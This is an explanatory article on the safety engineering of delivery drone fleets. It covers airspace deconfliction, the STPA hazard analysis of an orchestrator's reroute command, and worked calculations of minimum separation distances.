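# Safety assurance for fleets of delivery drones: keeping them apart, dividing control with an orchestrator, and recovering after an accident

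## How a delivery drone fleet works and who takes part

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a package from a shop, warehouse or clinic to a customer. Companies fly these drones in fleets, and no pilot steers each one by hand. An outside system, the orchestrator, assigns, plans and coordinates the flights. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Buhnova and Cioroaica, 2023) describes a wider ecosystem that includes the orchestrator, the drones, the businesses that use them, and the engineers and field workers who can intervene when something goes wrong. Public authorities are also part of the ecosystem. They license the operators and can close a piece of airspace at short notice, for instance around a visiting dignitary.

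A fleet can hurt people if a drone hits another aircraft or comes down on someone below. Most of the engineering goes into preventing these accidents, and the drone, the orchestrator and people each do part of that work.

### From order to return

Zipline began by flying blood to clinics in Rwanda in 2016 and now also delivers from Walmart stores in the United States. Customers see a drone option in the Walmart app if their address is within range, according to the company release *Walmart Expands Nation's Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Weight and size limit what drones can carry. Amazon's drones take nearly anything up to five pounds that fits in a large shoebox, and most orders arrive about an hour after checkout, according to *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026).

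While staff pack the goods and put them into a loading portal, the orchestrator picks a drone and plans its flight. The plan is declared as an operational intent, which is a set of airspace volumes the drone will use, each with a start and end time. If these volumes conflict with another flight's, the orchestrator changes the route or departure time.

Once airborne, the drone flies itself between waypoints, watches for obstacles, corrects for wind and reports its position. Drones from Wing, the Google-owned delivery company, cruise at about 60 miles an hour, 150 to 200 feet up, according to *Wing And Walmart Bring Drone Delivery To Memphis* (Koetsier, 2026). The orchestrator compares the reported positions with the operational intent to check conformance, which means that the drone is staying inside its declared plan.

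A remote pilot supervises many aircraft at once from a control centre. In slides for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, Zipline (2026) lists an approval for one pilot per 100 drones. At that ratio the pilot cannot follow each flight closely, so the drones and the orchestrator have to make routine corrections themselves.

At the customer's address, Zipline's drone stays roughly 330 feet up and lowers a pod on a tether (Wing also uses a tether). The drone then flies to a dock to wait for its next order. Zipline describes its docks as a mesh network and gives a service radius of 10 miles and a one-way range of 24 miles, so a drone doesn't have to return to where it started.

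Much of the work of a delivery drone fleet happens away from the aircraft. In Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, Keller Cliffton, Zipline's chief executive, and Eric Watson, its head of systems engineering and safety, say the drone makes up only 15% of the solution. The rest includes managing stock and fitting in with air traffic. *Meituan's Drone Delivery Infrastructure Goes Into Commercial Service* (Lu, 2026) describes a similar system at the Chinese company Meituan, with a winch-equipped drone, a ground hub for transferring packages, and an operations control system.

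Sometimes a flight cannot keep to its plan because it left late or met a stronger headwind than forecast. The operator must then replan at once, according to *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025), a simulation study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. If the drone is not back within an accepted plan in 60 seconds, a contingency must be declared, meaning that the flight abandons its plan and carries out a fallback such as landing early.

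### How much flying there is

Zipline (2026) announced on 14 July that it had completed more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries, a million of them in the previous year, and that about 70% of its flights are now in the United States. In June, Wing put its total at "well over one million" (sUAS News, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*, 2026). Meituan had flown more than 780,000 orders by the end of 2025, on 70 routes in cities including Shenzhen, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Dubai. Lu reports that one Meituan site can now handle as many as 400 orders a day, up from about 10. Flytrex, a smaller American operator, has passed 200,000 deliveries (McNabb, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, 2026).

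As of 19 August 2026, Amazon Prime Air reported delivering hundreds of thousands of packages that year. It was then making thousands of deliveries a day from 11 American sites, each covering about 175 square miles. That is an average of at least about 200 flights a day per site.

The companies report these totals themselves, and the totals overlap because Wing and Zipline both fly for Walmart. Walmart (2026) celebrated its millionth drone delivery on 29 May. By 5 November it reported more than two million, so a programme that had taken years to reach its first million roughly doubled its total in just over five months. Wing and Walmart alone want more than 270 locations by 2027.

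This growth has come before the United States finalized Part 108, its general rule for flights beyond a pilot's sight. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) still described the rule as a proposal in late August. Accidents have also continued. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that American investigators are examining the crash of an Amazon drone in Michigan.

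### One company's orchestrator and a shared network

When only one company delivers over a suburb, its orchestrator has the plan of every delivery drone there and can send new instructions to all of them. If a second company opens nearby, neither company's orchestrator can command the other's drones, so the two have to exchange plans. They do this through shared digital services called UAS traffic management, or UTM. UAS stands for uncrewed aircraft system, the regulators' term for a drone and its supporting equipment. Europe's version of UTM is U-space. A company that provides these services, to itself or to other operators, is called a service supplier.

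Jessen describes how suppliers coordinate without a central controller. A Discovery and Synchronization Service maintains a common picture of the airspace, so each supplier can find the flights relevant to its own. A separate gateway controls who may join the network, audits it and gives the regulator access. To add a flight, a supplier fetches the existing plans in the area and compares them with the new one in three dimensions and in time. It can register the new operational intent only if nothing overlaps, so the first supplier to register gets the space. If another supplier has registered a flight in the meantime, the fetched plans are out of date and the check starts again.

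Fleet software and UTM networks are both orchestrators, but they have quite different powers. Fleet software can delay one drone to make room for another and reroute both. A UTM network keeps accepted flight plans from overlapping in space and time, but leaves each company to reroute its own drones. Anyone who relies on an orchestrator in a safety argument has to specify which kind they mean.

American delivery drone fleets first shared airspace in the suburbs of Dallas. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Zipline and Wing to fly in the same airspace there, below 400 feet, with the industry managing the traffic under the agency's oversight. Flytrex and Wing followed in May 2025. Business Wire's *Flytrex, Wing Implement Commercial Strategic Flight Coordination in Overlapping Airspace* describes their operation as the first daily commercial use of the shared standard.

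The two companies have since reported making about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around Little Elm and Wylie, Texas, in January and February 2026, flying at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) gives their count of airspace conflicts as zero. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from the operators and is based on deconflicted operational intents, which are flight plans, so it does not show how close two drones came in the air. In Wylie, a Wing site lies 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. A drone at 60 miles an hour covers that distance in about 80 seconds, not much longer than the 60 seconds Jessen allows a straying flight before it must declare a contingency.

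### Three layers that keep aircraft apart

Separate flight plans keep aircraft apart only if everyone in the air has filed one and follows it, and often they don't. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (Sabet, 2026) lists what can go wrong after take-off: a delay at a landing pad, an aborted approach, a weak radio link, faulty navigation, or an aircraft that does not cooperate. Traffic management therefore works in three layers, each with less time to act than the one before.

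Strategic deconfliction, the planning described above, happens mostly before take-off, so it typically deals with a possible collision minutes or more in advance. It can also run during a flight, but slowly. Jessen simulated a new airspace restriction that forced 40 planned flights to replan while another drone, already airborne, had drifted off its plan. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, suppliers kept overtaking one another and having to repeat their checks, and the slowest checks took close to 30 seconds. That was nearly half of the minute available to the airborne drone, before anyone had worked out a new route or sent it to the drone. Strategic deconfliction is therefore of little use against a conflict less than about a minute away.

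Tactical separation fills the gap with small changes of speed or path in flight. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), for example, each drone follows a fixed route and changes only its speed. It gets its neighbours' positions, headings and speeds from Remote ID, an identification signal that the FAA requires most drones to broadcast. There is no agreed figure for how early this layer acts, but the layers on either side leave it the time from roughly the last minute to the last ten seconds.

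Tactical separation is also the least finished of the three. Sabet notes that official concepts for UTM include it but do not specify the messages it would need. In Sabet's view, neighbouring drones must know each other's positions and planned movements over the next few seconds, and be able to agree which gives way. Sabet built a radio system for exchanging these messages and tested it in a mix of real flights and simulation. It supported tactical separation at low to moderate densities, but moved towards cautious fallback behaviour as traffic grew denser or the radio link worsened.

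Detect-and-avoid (DAA) is the last resort. The drone itself senses another aircraft and steers away, without a shared plan or any message from the other aircraft. This matters most with crewed aircraft. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon Prime Air, mention patrol helicopters and hobbyists' paramotors, which turn often at low altitude and may carry no radio beacon. They write that a small drone can reliably detect such traffic only at less than a kilometre, which leaves seconds to decide. A rough calculation supports this: a drone at 27 metres a second and a helicopter at 50, flying head-on, would cover a kilometre between them in 13 seconds, and the drone needs part of that time to work out where the helicopter is heading.

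Callari and colleagues study a correspondingly simple manoeuvre. The drone commits to a preprogrammed sidestep, stays to one side of its route, and returns after a few tens of seconds. The sidestep takes several seconds and may move the drone only a few tens of metres, because a larger swerve could carry it into a building or the path of another delivery drone. The spacing that the planners chose therefore limits how far a drone can dodge.

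### When separation fails anyway

Minimum separation is the smallest distance allowed between two aircraft, and any closer pass is a loss of separation. Iqbal and colleagues use 40 metres between drones in their example, but other studies use different distances. Many of them also count near mid-air collisions, which are passes closer than a threshold set by each study (100 metres in *Runtime Safety Filtering*). Their counts are therefore not directly comparable.

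Iqbal and colleagues analyse the hazard of a drone breaching its minimum separation from another drone. This raises the questions of what happens in the drone and the whole ecosystem after a breach, when the drone should adapt by itself, and when the orchestrator must step in with a plan that involves the other drones and people on the ground.

In onboard self-adaptation, a drone changes its speed, path or mode without waiting for an instruction. Zipline's aircraft have such a protocol, which switches between two flight computers and recently saved a delivery in mid-flight, according to the Sequoia Capital interview. Iqbal and colleagues want drones to adapt to each other's faults too. Each drone would share a digital twin, a model of its declared behaviour fed with live data. A neighbour would compare the twin with what the drone does, and would keep away, slow down or stop if the two diverged.

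Under a proposed rule for the orchestrator, when nobody can link the hazard or accident to a cause, an outside controller must draw up a plan for the remaining drones, businesses, engineers and field workers to work together. The ecosystem should deal with the problem within a set time, though the proposal doesn't say how long. It should not stop monitoring the failed drone too early, since the drone may still recover.

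The paper illustrates these ideas with an example of two drones and does not measure how well they work. Its rule for calling in the orchestrator can also leave too little time to act. Two drones flying head-on at 60 miles an hour each, 40 metres apart, are three quarters of a second from colliding. Nobody can diagnose a cause or send an instruction in that time, so the drones must rely on responses already stored on board. The orchestrator can help in the minute before, when a drone first leaves its plan, and again afterwards, when the rest of the fleet still has to land or find a way round.

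## Finding the hazards of the whole fleet

Engineers have to work out a drone's stored responses and the orchestrator's instructions before the fleet flies, so they need a list of what can go wrong. Traditional methods for making that list break the system into parts. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. With either method, they can give each failure a probability and combine these into a probability for the whole system.

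This approach assumes that components behave in the system as they do on the test bench, operate independently, and have no feedback loops between them (Leveson and Thomas, 2018, *STPA Handbook*). These assumptions were accurate enough for older electromechanical machines, but they fit software badly, because software can do exactly what its requirements call for and still cause an accident.

The Mars Polar Lander is one of their examples. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal sensor behaviour, but the software requirements left it out, and the engines shut down 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine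 off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the device disabled them, and tow trucks had to haul them off at the other side.

A delivery fleet can have the same kind of accident. Suppose drone A meets a helicopter and dodges a few tens of metres to the right, as its designers intended. In the same few seconds, the orchestrator moves drone B onto a new path just to the right of A's route, where the filed plans show free space. The drones collide, although every radio, sensor and program worked. An engineer who examined A, B and the orchestrator separately would pass all three.

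### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson and Thomas teach, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people or machines controlling the system don't keep it within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

Analysts first agree with stakeholders on the losses they want to prevent. For a delivery fleet, these would include injury or death, damage to aircraft and property, and failed deliveries. The list can contain anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable.

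They then identify the hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Designers must be able to control a hazard, so a gust of wind is not one. "The radio fails" is not one either, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas's first example of a hazard is aircraft violating minimum separation. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten, all worded at the level of the whole system.

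Each hazard can be reversed to give a safety constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft come too close, the constraint is that they must keep the minimum separation. Leveson and Thomas add a second constraint for when the first one fails, which is that someone or something must detect the breach and act to prevent a collision. For a fleet, this second constraint covers what the drones and the orchestrator do after a breach.

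The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In a delivery fleet the aviation authority sits at the top, then the operating company with its orchestrator and remote pilots, then each drone's flight computer, then the motors. Each controller has a procedure for choosing commands. It also has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thruster in flight because its process model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. People have process models too, and a remote pilot who supervises 100 drones may believe that one of them is hovering when it has begun to descend.

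Just drawing the diagram can expose flaws. It may show that a controller can send a command but has no report to base it on, or that two controllers can command the same drone with nothing to settle a conflict. When two companies share a suburb, the diagram has no command arrow from one company's orchestrator to the other's drones. An arrow means only that a command can be sent, and it may not be carried out.

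Analysts then take each command and look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas give four kinds:

- the controller does not send a command that the situation requires
- the controller sends a command that creates a hazard
- the controller sends a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order
- a command that lasts over time stops too soon or goes on too long

They describe these four kinds as provably complete, but finding the situations in which a command becomes unsafe depends on the analysts' knowledge. The orchestrator's command to land drone B is harmless over a dock but dangerous over a motorway, so the analysts must state the context of each unsafe control action.

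In the last step, analysts ask why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a good command might have no effect.

### An earlier analysis of a single drone

Iqbal and colleagues based their drone safety requirements on an STPA in *Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements for Small Drone Operations* by Plioutsias, Karanikas and Chatzimihailidou (2017). The analysis covers a small rotary drone that one person flies with a remote controller and a display. The three researchers defined three hazards: unsafe separation from the ground or objects on it, uncontrolled flight over a congested area, and unsafe separation from other powered aircraft. They examined nine commands, such as ascend, turn and deactivate, and found 20 unsafe control actions and 31 causal factors. They then derived 70 safety requirements from these and divided them among the aviation authority, the manufacturer, the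 user and the drone's automation.

Plioutsias and colleagues then read the manuals of 19 popular drones to see how many requirements each one met. Of the requirements assigned to automation, the best model met 79% and the worst 21%. More expensive drones tended to meet more of them, with a rank correlation between price and automation score of 0.82 at April 2016 prices and 0.59 at May 2017 prices. The researchers relied on what the manufacturers documented and did not fly the drones to check.

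Much of this analysis carries over to a delivery fleet. Sixteen of the 20 unsafe control actions can bring the drone too close to another aircraft, and the causal factors include radio interference, flat batteries and poor information about how many other drones are flying nearby. But the first requirement is that the operator keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, which a pilot responsible for 100 drones many miles away cannot do. The control structure also has no orchestrator. And all 20 unsafe control actions concern a command that the operator gives or fails to give, so the analysis leaves out commands that come too late or stop too soon, which are a large part of the danger when an orchestrator has only about a minute to act.

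### The three phases of the 2023 process

Iqbal and colleagues add the orchestrator and recovery. In their three-phase process, steps H1 to H4 identify hazards, U1 to U5 deal with unsafe control actions, and F1 to F4 cover causal factors and the return to normal operation. They often refer only to "the system", so the division between drone and orchestrator in this table is partly an interpretation.

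| Step | What the drone needs | What the orchestrator needs |
|---|---|---|
| H1: describe the system and its boundary | A description of its airframe, software controller and navigation system | A place in the description, along with other drones, businesses and field workers |
| H2: define hazards and safety constraints | Responsibilities for its controller, and the quantities it must track | The same, for the fleet |
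| H3: list unsafe control actions | A list of its own commands that would break a constraint | A list of its instructions that would break one |
| H4: set a feedback procedure | A way to report a hazard or accident | A way to receive the report and respond |
| U1: define the accident, such as a crash | A response of its own | A response for the whole ecosystem |
| U2: define the hazard, a breach of minimum separation | A way to reconfigure itself | Some means of outside control if the drone does not return to safe behaviour |
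| U3: deal with a hazard that has no known cause | Self-adaptation, if it is flying autonomously | A plan that involves the remaining drones and people |
| U4: set a time limit | A response within the limit | A response within the limit |
| U5: keep monitoring | Continued position reports, if it can send them | Continued watch on the failed drone |
| F1: define causes, such as lost connections, bad surroundings or internal faults | An action for each cause | An action for each cause |
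| F2: analyse the risks and plan | Its own analysis when it is in control | An analysis, and a plan to share with drones and people |
| F3: develop recovery paths | The ability to carry out its part | A path for each hazardous situation |
| F4: learn from the outcome | Data on what happened | A way to improve the recovery strategy |

The recovery steps, which go beyond ordinary hazard analysis, are the most useful addition for a fleet because the drones still flying after a crash need somewhere to go.

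The middle phase is weaker. In Leveson and Thomas's scheme, an unsafe control action specifies a controller, a command and a situation. Step U2 specifies a hazard but not the command that would cause it, and U3 to U5 are rules for responding to trouble. Iqbal and colleagues call for a list of unsafe control actions in H3 but do not publish one for the orchestrator, so an engineer who wants to use their process has to make that list first.

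Step U3, which calls in the orchestrator when the cause is unknown, also seems at odds with the handbook's constraint. Leveson and Thomas require action whenever aircraft come too close, whatever the cause. Engineers need to know the cause to redesign the system, but a controller in the middle of a conflict needs to know where the drones are and how fast they are closing. It would be safer to start the orchestrator's plan as soon as drones come too close, or better still when one first departs from its own plan, and to diagnose the cause later.

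A traditional failure analysis would also find the causes listed in F1, since in each one either something breaks or the surroundings turn bad. The collision between the dodging drone and the rerouted one fits none of these causes, although Iqbal and colleagues cite poor coordination between controllers as something STPA can catch.

There is little evidence for the process. The two-drone example draws on a logistics project in which drones carry sensors to remote sites, and a drone and a ground robot deliver packages together in a hospital. Without a simulation or flight trial, nobody can tell how many hazards the process would find in a working fleet, or whether two teams that followed it would produce similar lists.

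### Working through one command

A small example is enough to start the missing list. Suppose one company's orchestrator controls two drones, A and B. Strong wind has pushed A off its plan and towards B's route, and the orchestrator can send the command "reroute drone B". When B receives the command, it leaves its route and follows a diversion until the orchestrator releases it. The hazard is that B breaches the minimum separation from A or from another aircraft.

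| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe control action | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The orchestrator does not reroute B while A is drifting towards B's route | The orchestrator must reroute B whenever A's predicted path comes within the minimum separation of B's |
| Sent wrongly | The orchestrator reroutes B onto a path that brings it too close to drone C | Before sending a diversion, the orchestrator must check it against the plans and latest reported positions of all nearby aircraft |
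| Too early or too late | The orchestrator reroutes B when B no longer has time to turn clear of A | The command must reach B at least as many seconds before the predicted breach as B needs to turn clear |
| Stopped too soon | The orchestrator releases B to its old route while A is still drifting close to it | The orchestrator must keep B on the diversion until A has landed or is clear of B's remaining route |

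The second requirement includes reported positions as well as plans because A is assumed to be away from its planned position. A check against plans alone would allow a diversion that runs into A.

An operator can turn the timing requirement into a time budget. Suppose the breach is 60 seconds away when A leaves its plan, B needs 10 seconds to turn clear, and it takes 5 seconds for the message to reach B and for B to confirm it. If the orchestrator has to clear the diversion through a busy shared network, the check may take close to 30 seconds, as the slowest did in Jessen's simulation. That leaves 15 seconds for the orchestrator to detect the drift and choose a path. The 5 and 10 seconds are illustrative, but a real operator could measure both. If the orchestrator sends the command too early, it has only a rough estimate of where the wind is taking A and may send B to the wrong side.

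The fourth row depends on how engineers build the command. Leveson and Thomas apply "stopped too soon" only to commands that last over time, as this diversion does. If the orchestrator instead sent B a new route as a single command, the row would be empty, and the same danger would appear under a separate "resume your old route" command sent too early. A diversion can also last too long, leaving B without enough charge to reach a dock.

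To find causes, Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sorts them into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble lies. For the reroute, they might look like this:

- The orchestrator has A's correct position but its software dismisses the drift as a measurement error.
- A's position reports stop, and the orchestrator goes on using the last one, which had A on its plan.
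- The orchestrator sends the reroute, but B's radio link has dropped.
- B receives the reroute but cannot follow it against the wind.

A drone that has been silent for a few seconds should count as off its plan, and B should confirm each reroute. Confirmation also guards against a flaw that Leveson and Thomas describe as common, in which a controller assumes that its earlier command worked. If the orchestrator records B as moved when B never got the message, nothing prompts it to send the message again. To cover attacks, analysts also ask at this stage whether someone could forge, alter or block the reports and commands.

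### When several controllers act at once

In the table, only the orchestrator steers B, but in practice B's own avoidance software may act at the same time. The orchestrator might send B left while the software turns it right, even though either command alone would have been safe. Checking commands one at a time is a poor way to find such cases.

Two doctoral theses from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extend STPA to deal with this. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, observes that when controllers depend on one another, safety depends partly on how they coordinate. Johnson's extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps in which analysts examine four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination. Johnson applied it to the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, where it produced hazardous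 scenarios and recommendations beyond those in the official hazard analysis.

*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) uses a method called STPA-Teaming to look for unsafe combinations of commands. It searches for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. For drone B, a gap would mean that B's software waits for the orchestrator while the orchestrator relies on B's software, so neither moves B. In an overlap, both move it. A transfer goes wrong if the orchestrator releases B just as B's software hands control back. In a mismatch, the controller responsible for keeping B clear lacks the power to do so, for example because B belongs to another company.

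If each of ten drones can either dodge or hold its course, there are 1,024 possible combinations, even before considering timing or direction. Kopeikin therefore uses an algorithm that groups the combinations at a more abstract level and automates part of the work. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, applying STPA-Teaming revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

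Both theses applied the methods to aircraft that work with human crews, which is a different setting from a suburb full of delivery drones from rival companies. Their categories still suit the suburb better than the single-controller method does. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025) is a more recent example of work on the coordination method.

Onboard software that changes a drone's behaviour in flight needs the same scrutiny. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) deals with this kind of software, which can itself contribute to a hazard. For example, a drone that slows down to protect itself may endanger the drone behind it. Analysts should therefore give the adapting software its own box in the control structure and its own table of unsafe control actions.

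*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) also applies the method to electric aircraft that take off and land vertically, and offers the results to regulators as material for new rules. Fleet operators have some reason to do this work without waiting for such rules. According to Aniculaesei (2026), in *Regulatory Frameworks and Development Standards for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, European drone rules express their safety aims mainly through the approval of operations, and do not prescribe how companies should develop and verify the drone and its software. Somebody therefore has to turn those aims into requirements that a programmer can meet and a tester can check, and a table like the one for "reroute drone B" is one way to do it.

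### Hazards without probabilities

STPA gives no probability for any hazard it finds, and its users defend this as deliberate. Plioutsias and colleagues argue that people can calculate the probability of an accident in a complex system only by leaving out causes that are not random or for which nobody has data. A wrong assumption in the orchestrator's software, for example, has no failure rate. Leveson and Thomas point to an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

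The argument about the limits of the numbers is persuasive, but an operator still has to make choices that numbers would help with. STPA traces every unsafe control action to a loss, so analysts can rank the actions by how bad the loss would be, but not by how often they will happen. If a radio dropout and a rare software fault could both end in the same collision, STPA can't help a company with the money to fix only one of them decide which to fix. It also can't tell a regulator whether a fleet is as safe as crewed aviation.

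One way round this is to find the dangerous situations with STPA and measure them with simulation. Plioutsias and colleagues describe a 2005 approach by Kuchar that used a fault tree to estimate the chance of a particular kind of close encounter, and repeated simulation to estimate the chance that the encounter would end in a collision. STPA could identify encounters that a fault tree would miss, such as the late reroute, but their frequencies would still have to come from flight records.

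Leveson and Thomas also write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so the claim needs independent testing. The extra scenarios are an advantage only if they are real hazards and the company has time to deal with them.

STPA requires some numbers that it does not supply. Plioutsias and colleagues write "TBD" (to be defined) for the distance a drone must keep from other aircraft, so the 40 metres that Iqbal and colleagues use does not come from their work. All four requirements for "reroute drone B" depend on that distance, so nobody can test whether an orchestrator meets them until someone chooses the distance.

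## Choosing the minimum distance between drones

The right minimum depends on how fast the drones fly, how accurately they measure their positions, how quickly they react, and how much risk the authorities will accept. These factors differ from fleet to fleet, and the industry has not agreed on one figure. Published distances range from a few metres to about 600 metres, partly because some define a collision or a dangerous pass and others are the separation drones are supposed to keep.

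### The distances in use

Iqbal and colleagues state their 40-metre minimum as a requirement, without deriving it, and add that a drone should keep a larger distance in bad weather. Zongo and Wei, in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, chose 100 metres for simulated package-delivery traffic. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, used 50 metres and wrote that drone operations typically need 50 to 200 metres. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) assumes 300 metres for aircraft flying through shared corridors.

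Other figures come from work on collisions with crewed aircraft. ASTM International's F3442, a detect-and-avoid standard for small drones, is mainly meant to protect people in crewed aircraft. Crewed aviation also has a long-standing definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) proposed an equivalent with smaller distances for encounters between drones in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The smallest distance comes from Callari and colleagues at Amazon, who needed a rule for deciding when a simulated drone and a crewed aircraft had collided.

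| Distance | Where it comes from | What it protects or marks |
|---|---|---|
| Usually quoted as 2,000 feet (610 m) horizontally and 250 feet (76 m) vertically | ASTM F3442 | The space around a crewed aircraft that a small drone should stay out of |
| 500 feet (150 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically | Crewed aviation | A near mid-air collision between crewed aircraft |
| 300 m | *Decentralized Coordination* | The gap between aircraft in simulated corridors |
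| 100 m horizontally | Zongo and Wei | The gap between simulated delivery drones; any closer pass counts as a near mid-air collision |
| 50 m | Rahman and colleagues | A circle around each drone that others should not enter |
| 40 m | Iqbal and colleagues | The gap between two drones |
| 50 feet (15 m) horizontally and 15 feet (4.6 m) vertically | Weinert and colleagues | A near mid-air collision between small drones |
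| A cylinder 7 m in radius and 7 m high | Callari and colleagues | A collision with a helicopter, aeroplane or ultralight |

Amazon's cylinder does not show how far apart drones should fly, because a drone that came within 8 metres of a helicopter would count as safe in that simulation.

### Adding up the errors and delays

One way to set a minimum distance is to work out how much space the drones use up before they can respond. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), a literature review, groups the factors that affect separation into vehicle characteristics, the environment, and total system error. Total system error combines navigation error, the gap between an aircraft's actual position and the position its instruments show, with flight technical error, the distance it strays from its intended path. Wind increases flight technical error.

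Suppose two drones, both able to hover, fly straight at each other at 20 metres per second each, so the gap between them closes at 40 metres per second. It takes 2 seconds for the position reports to arrive, the software to recognise the conflict and the drones to begin slowing. Each drone then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and each may be up to 10 metres from its reported position.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
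|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2 s × 40 m/s | 80 |
| Braking | 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 m for each drone | 100 |
| Position error | 10 m for each drone | 20 |
| **Needed to avoid contact** | | **200** |
| Minimum separation to preserve | | 40 |
| **Needed to keep the minimum** | | **240** |

The calculation treats the drones as points, so a real operator would add their width.

At this closing speed, the drones close 40 metres in one second, so they cannot wait until they breach the minimum distance to react. They also need an alert distance, which here is 240 metres, or six seconds before they would collide. The minimum distance is the gap that should remain after they react.

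The alert distance is sensitive to the assumptions. At 60 miles an hour, Wing's cruising speed, it grows to about 350 metres, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. If the drones report their positions once a second, each lost report adds a second of delay, which adds 40 metres to the alert distance. Zongo and Wei tested satellite-navigation errors of up to 60 metres in each direction. If each drone's error were 60 metres instead of 10, the alert distance would rise from 240 metres to 340.

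Adding the largest errors together is cautious, since both drones will rarely have their largest errors at the same moment. But it also limits the probability of a loss of separation. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) explains why for aircraft that coordinate their paths. Let R be the minimum distance and e an allowance for the error in the two aircraft's relative position. If the planner keeps the reported distance above R + e, the true distance can fall to R only when the error exceeds e. The probability of a loss of separation is then no greater than the probability of such an error, whatever the shape of the error distribution. In the example, R is 40 metres and e is 20, so the drones should stay at least 60 metres apart according to their reports. The guarantee covers only position error, and it depends on the drones flying the planned paths.

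### Drones that cannot stop

The braking row does not apply to a drone that relies on its wings for lift, because it cannot stop in the air and has to turn, climb or descend instead. Zongo and Wei modelled their drones on Amazon's MK30 and let them fly at 7.5 to 36 metres a second. Even at minimum speed, two such drones flying head-on would close at 15 metres a second and cross the last 40 metres in under three seconds.

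With the same speeds, delay and errors, each drone could turn away at 4 metres per second squared instead of braking, which means banking about 22 degrees. They need to pass with 60 metres between their reported positions. If both turn right, they have to begin turning about 166 metres apart, and the 2-second delay adds 80 metres, for a total of about 245 metres. This is close to the braking figure, but it requires both drones to turn in compatible directions. If one turns and the other flies straight on, the total rises to about 305 metres.

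Turning distance grows roughly in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows roughly with its square, because the time needed to move a given distance sideways hardly changes with speed. At 60 miles an hour, two turning drones would need about 325 metres, compared with 350 for two braking ones.

The minimum distance and the width of the avoidance corridor have to be chosen together. In Amazon's main simulations, a drone could move up to 30 metres from its planned path. That is enough to miss a helicopter by more than 7 metres, but not to stay 40 metres from another drone flying straight along the same line. To keep that distance, both drones would have to move, or the planners would have to allow more space.

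### What position and speed errors do to detection

The calculations above assume that the software recognises a conflict as soon as the drones reach the alert distance. Rahman and colleagues studied how errors in the reported positions and speeds make that assumption false.

Their method predicts where two drones will go if both keep their current speed and direction. It flags a conflict if they would come within 50 metres of each other in the next 15 seconds. The researchers tested position errors and speed errors separately, drawing 10,000 random errors for each encounter. They took the sizes of the errors from ADS-L, a broadcast format proposed for U-space in which aircraft report their position and velocity.

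When the drones were exactly 15 seconds from a breach, the software detected the conflict 46.55% of the time on average with position errors and 48.25% with speed errors. Rates near 50% are expected here because the encounters were right on the boundary where software with perfect data would switch from "no conflict" to "conflict", so errors could push the result either way. Detection improves as the drones get closer.

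A position error shifts the predicted miss distance by the same amount however far apart the drones are. The effect of a speed error grows with the length of the prediction. An error of 1 metre per second puts the predicted position off by 15 metres after 15 seconds. This effect shrinks as the drones approach each other, because the prediction covers less time.

Grazing conflicts are the hardest to detect, because a small error can make two drones that will pass 45 metres apart appear to pass outside the 50-metre circle. With position accuracy described as 30 metres, the chance of never detecting such a conflict was 0.319% with a 5-second look-ahead. It fell to 0.089% with 6 seconds and 0.025% with 7, because each additional report was another opportunity to detect the conflict. For drones on course for a direct hit, the chance was effectively zero.

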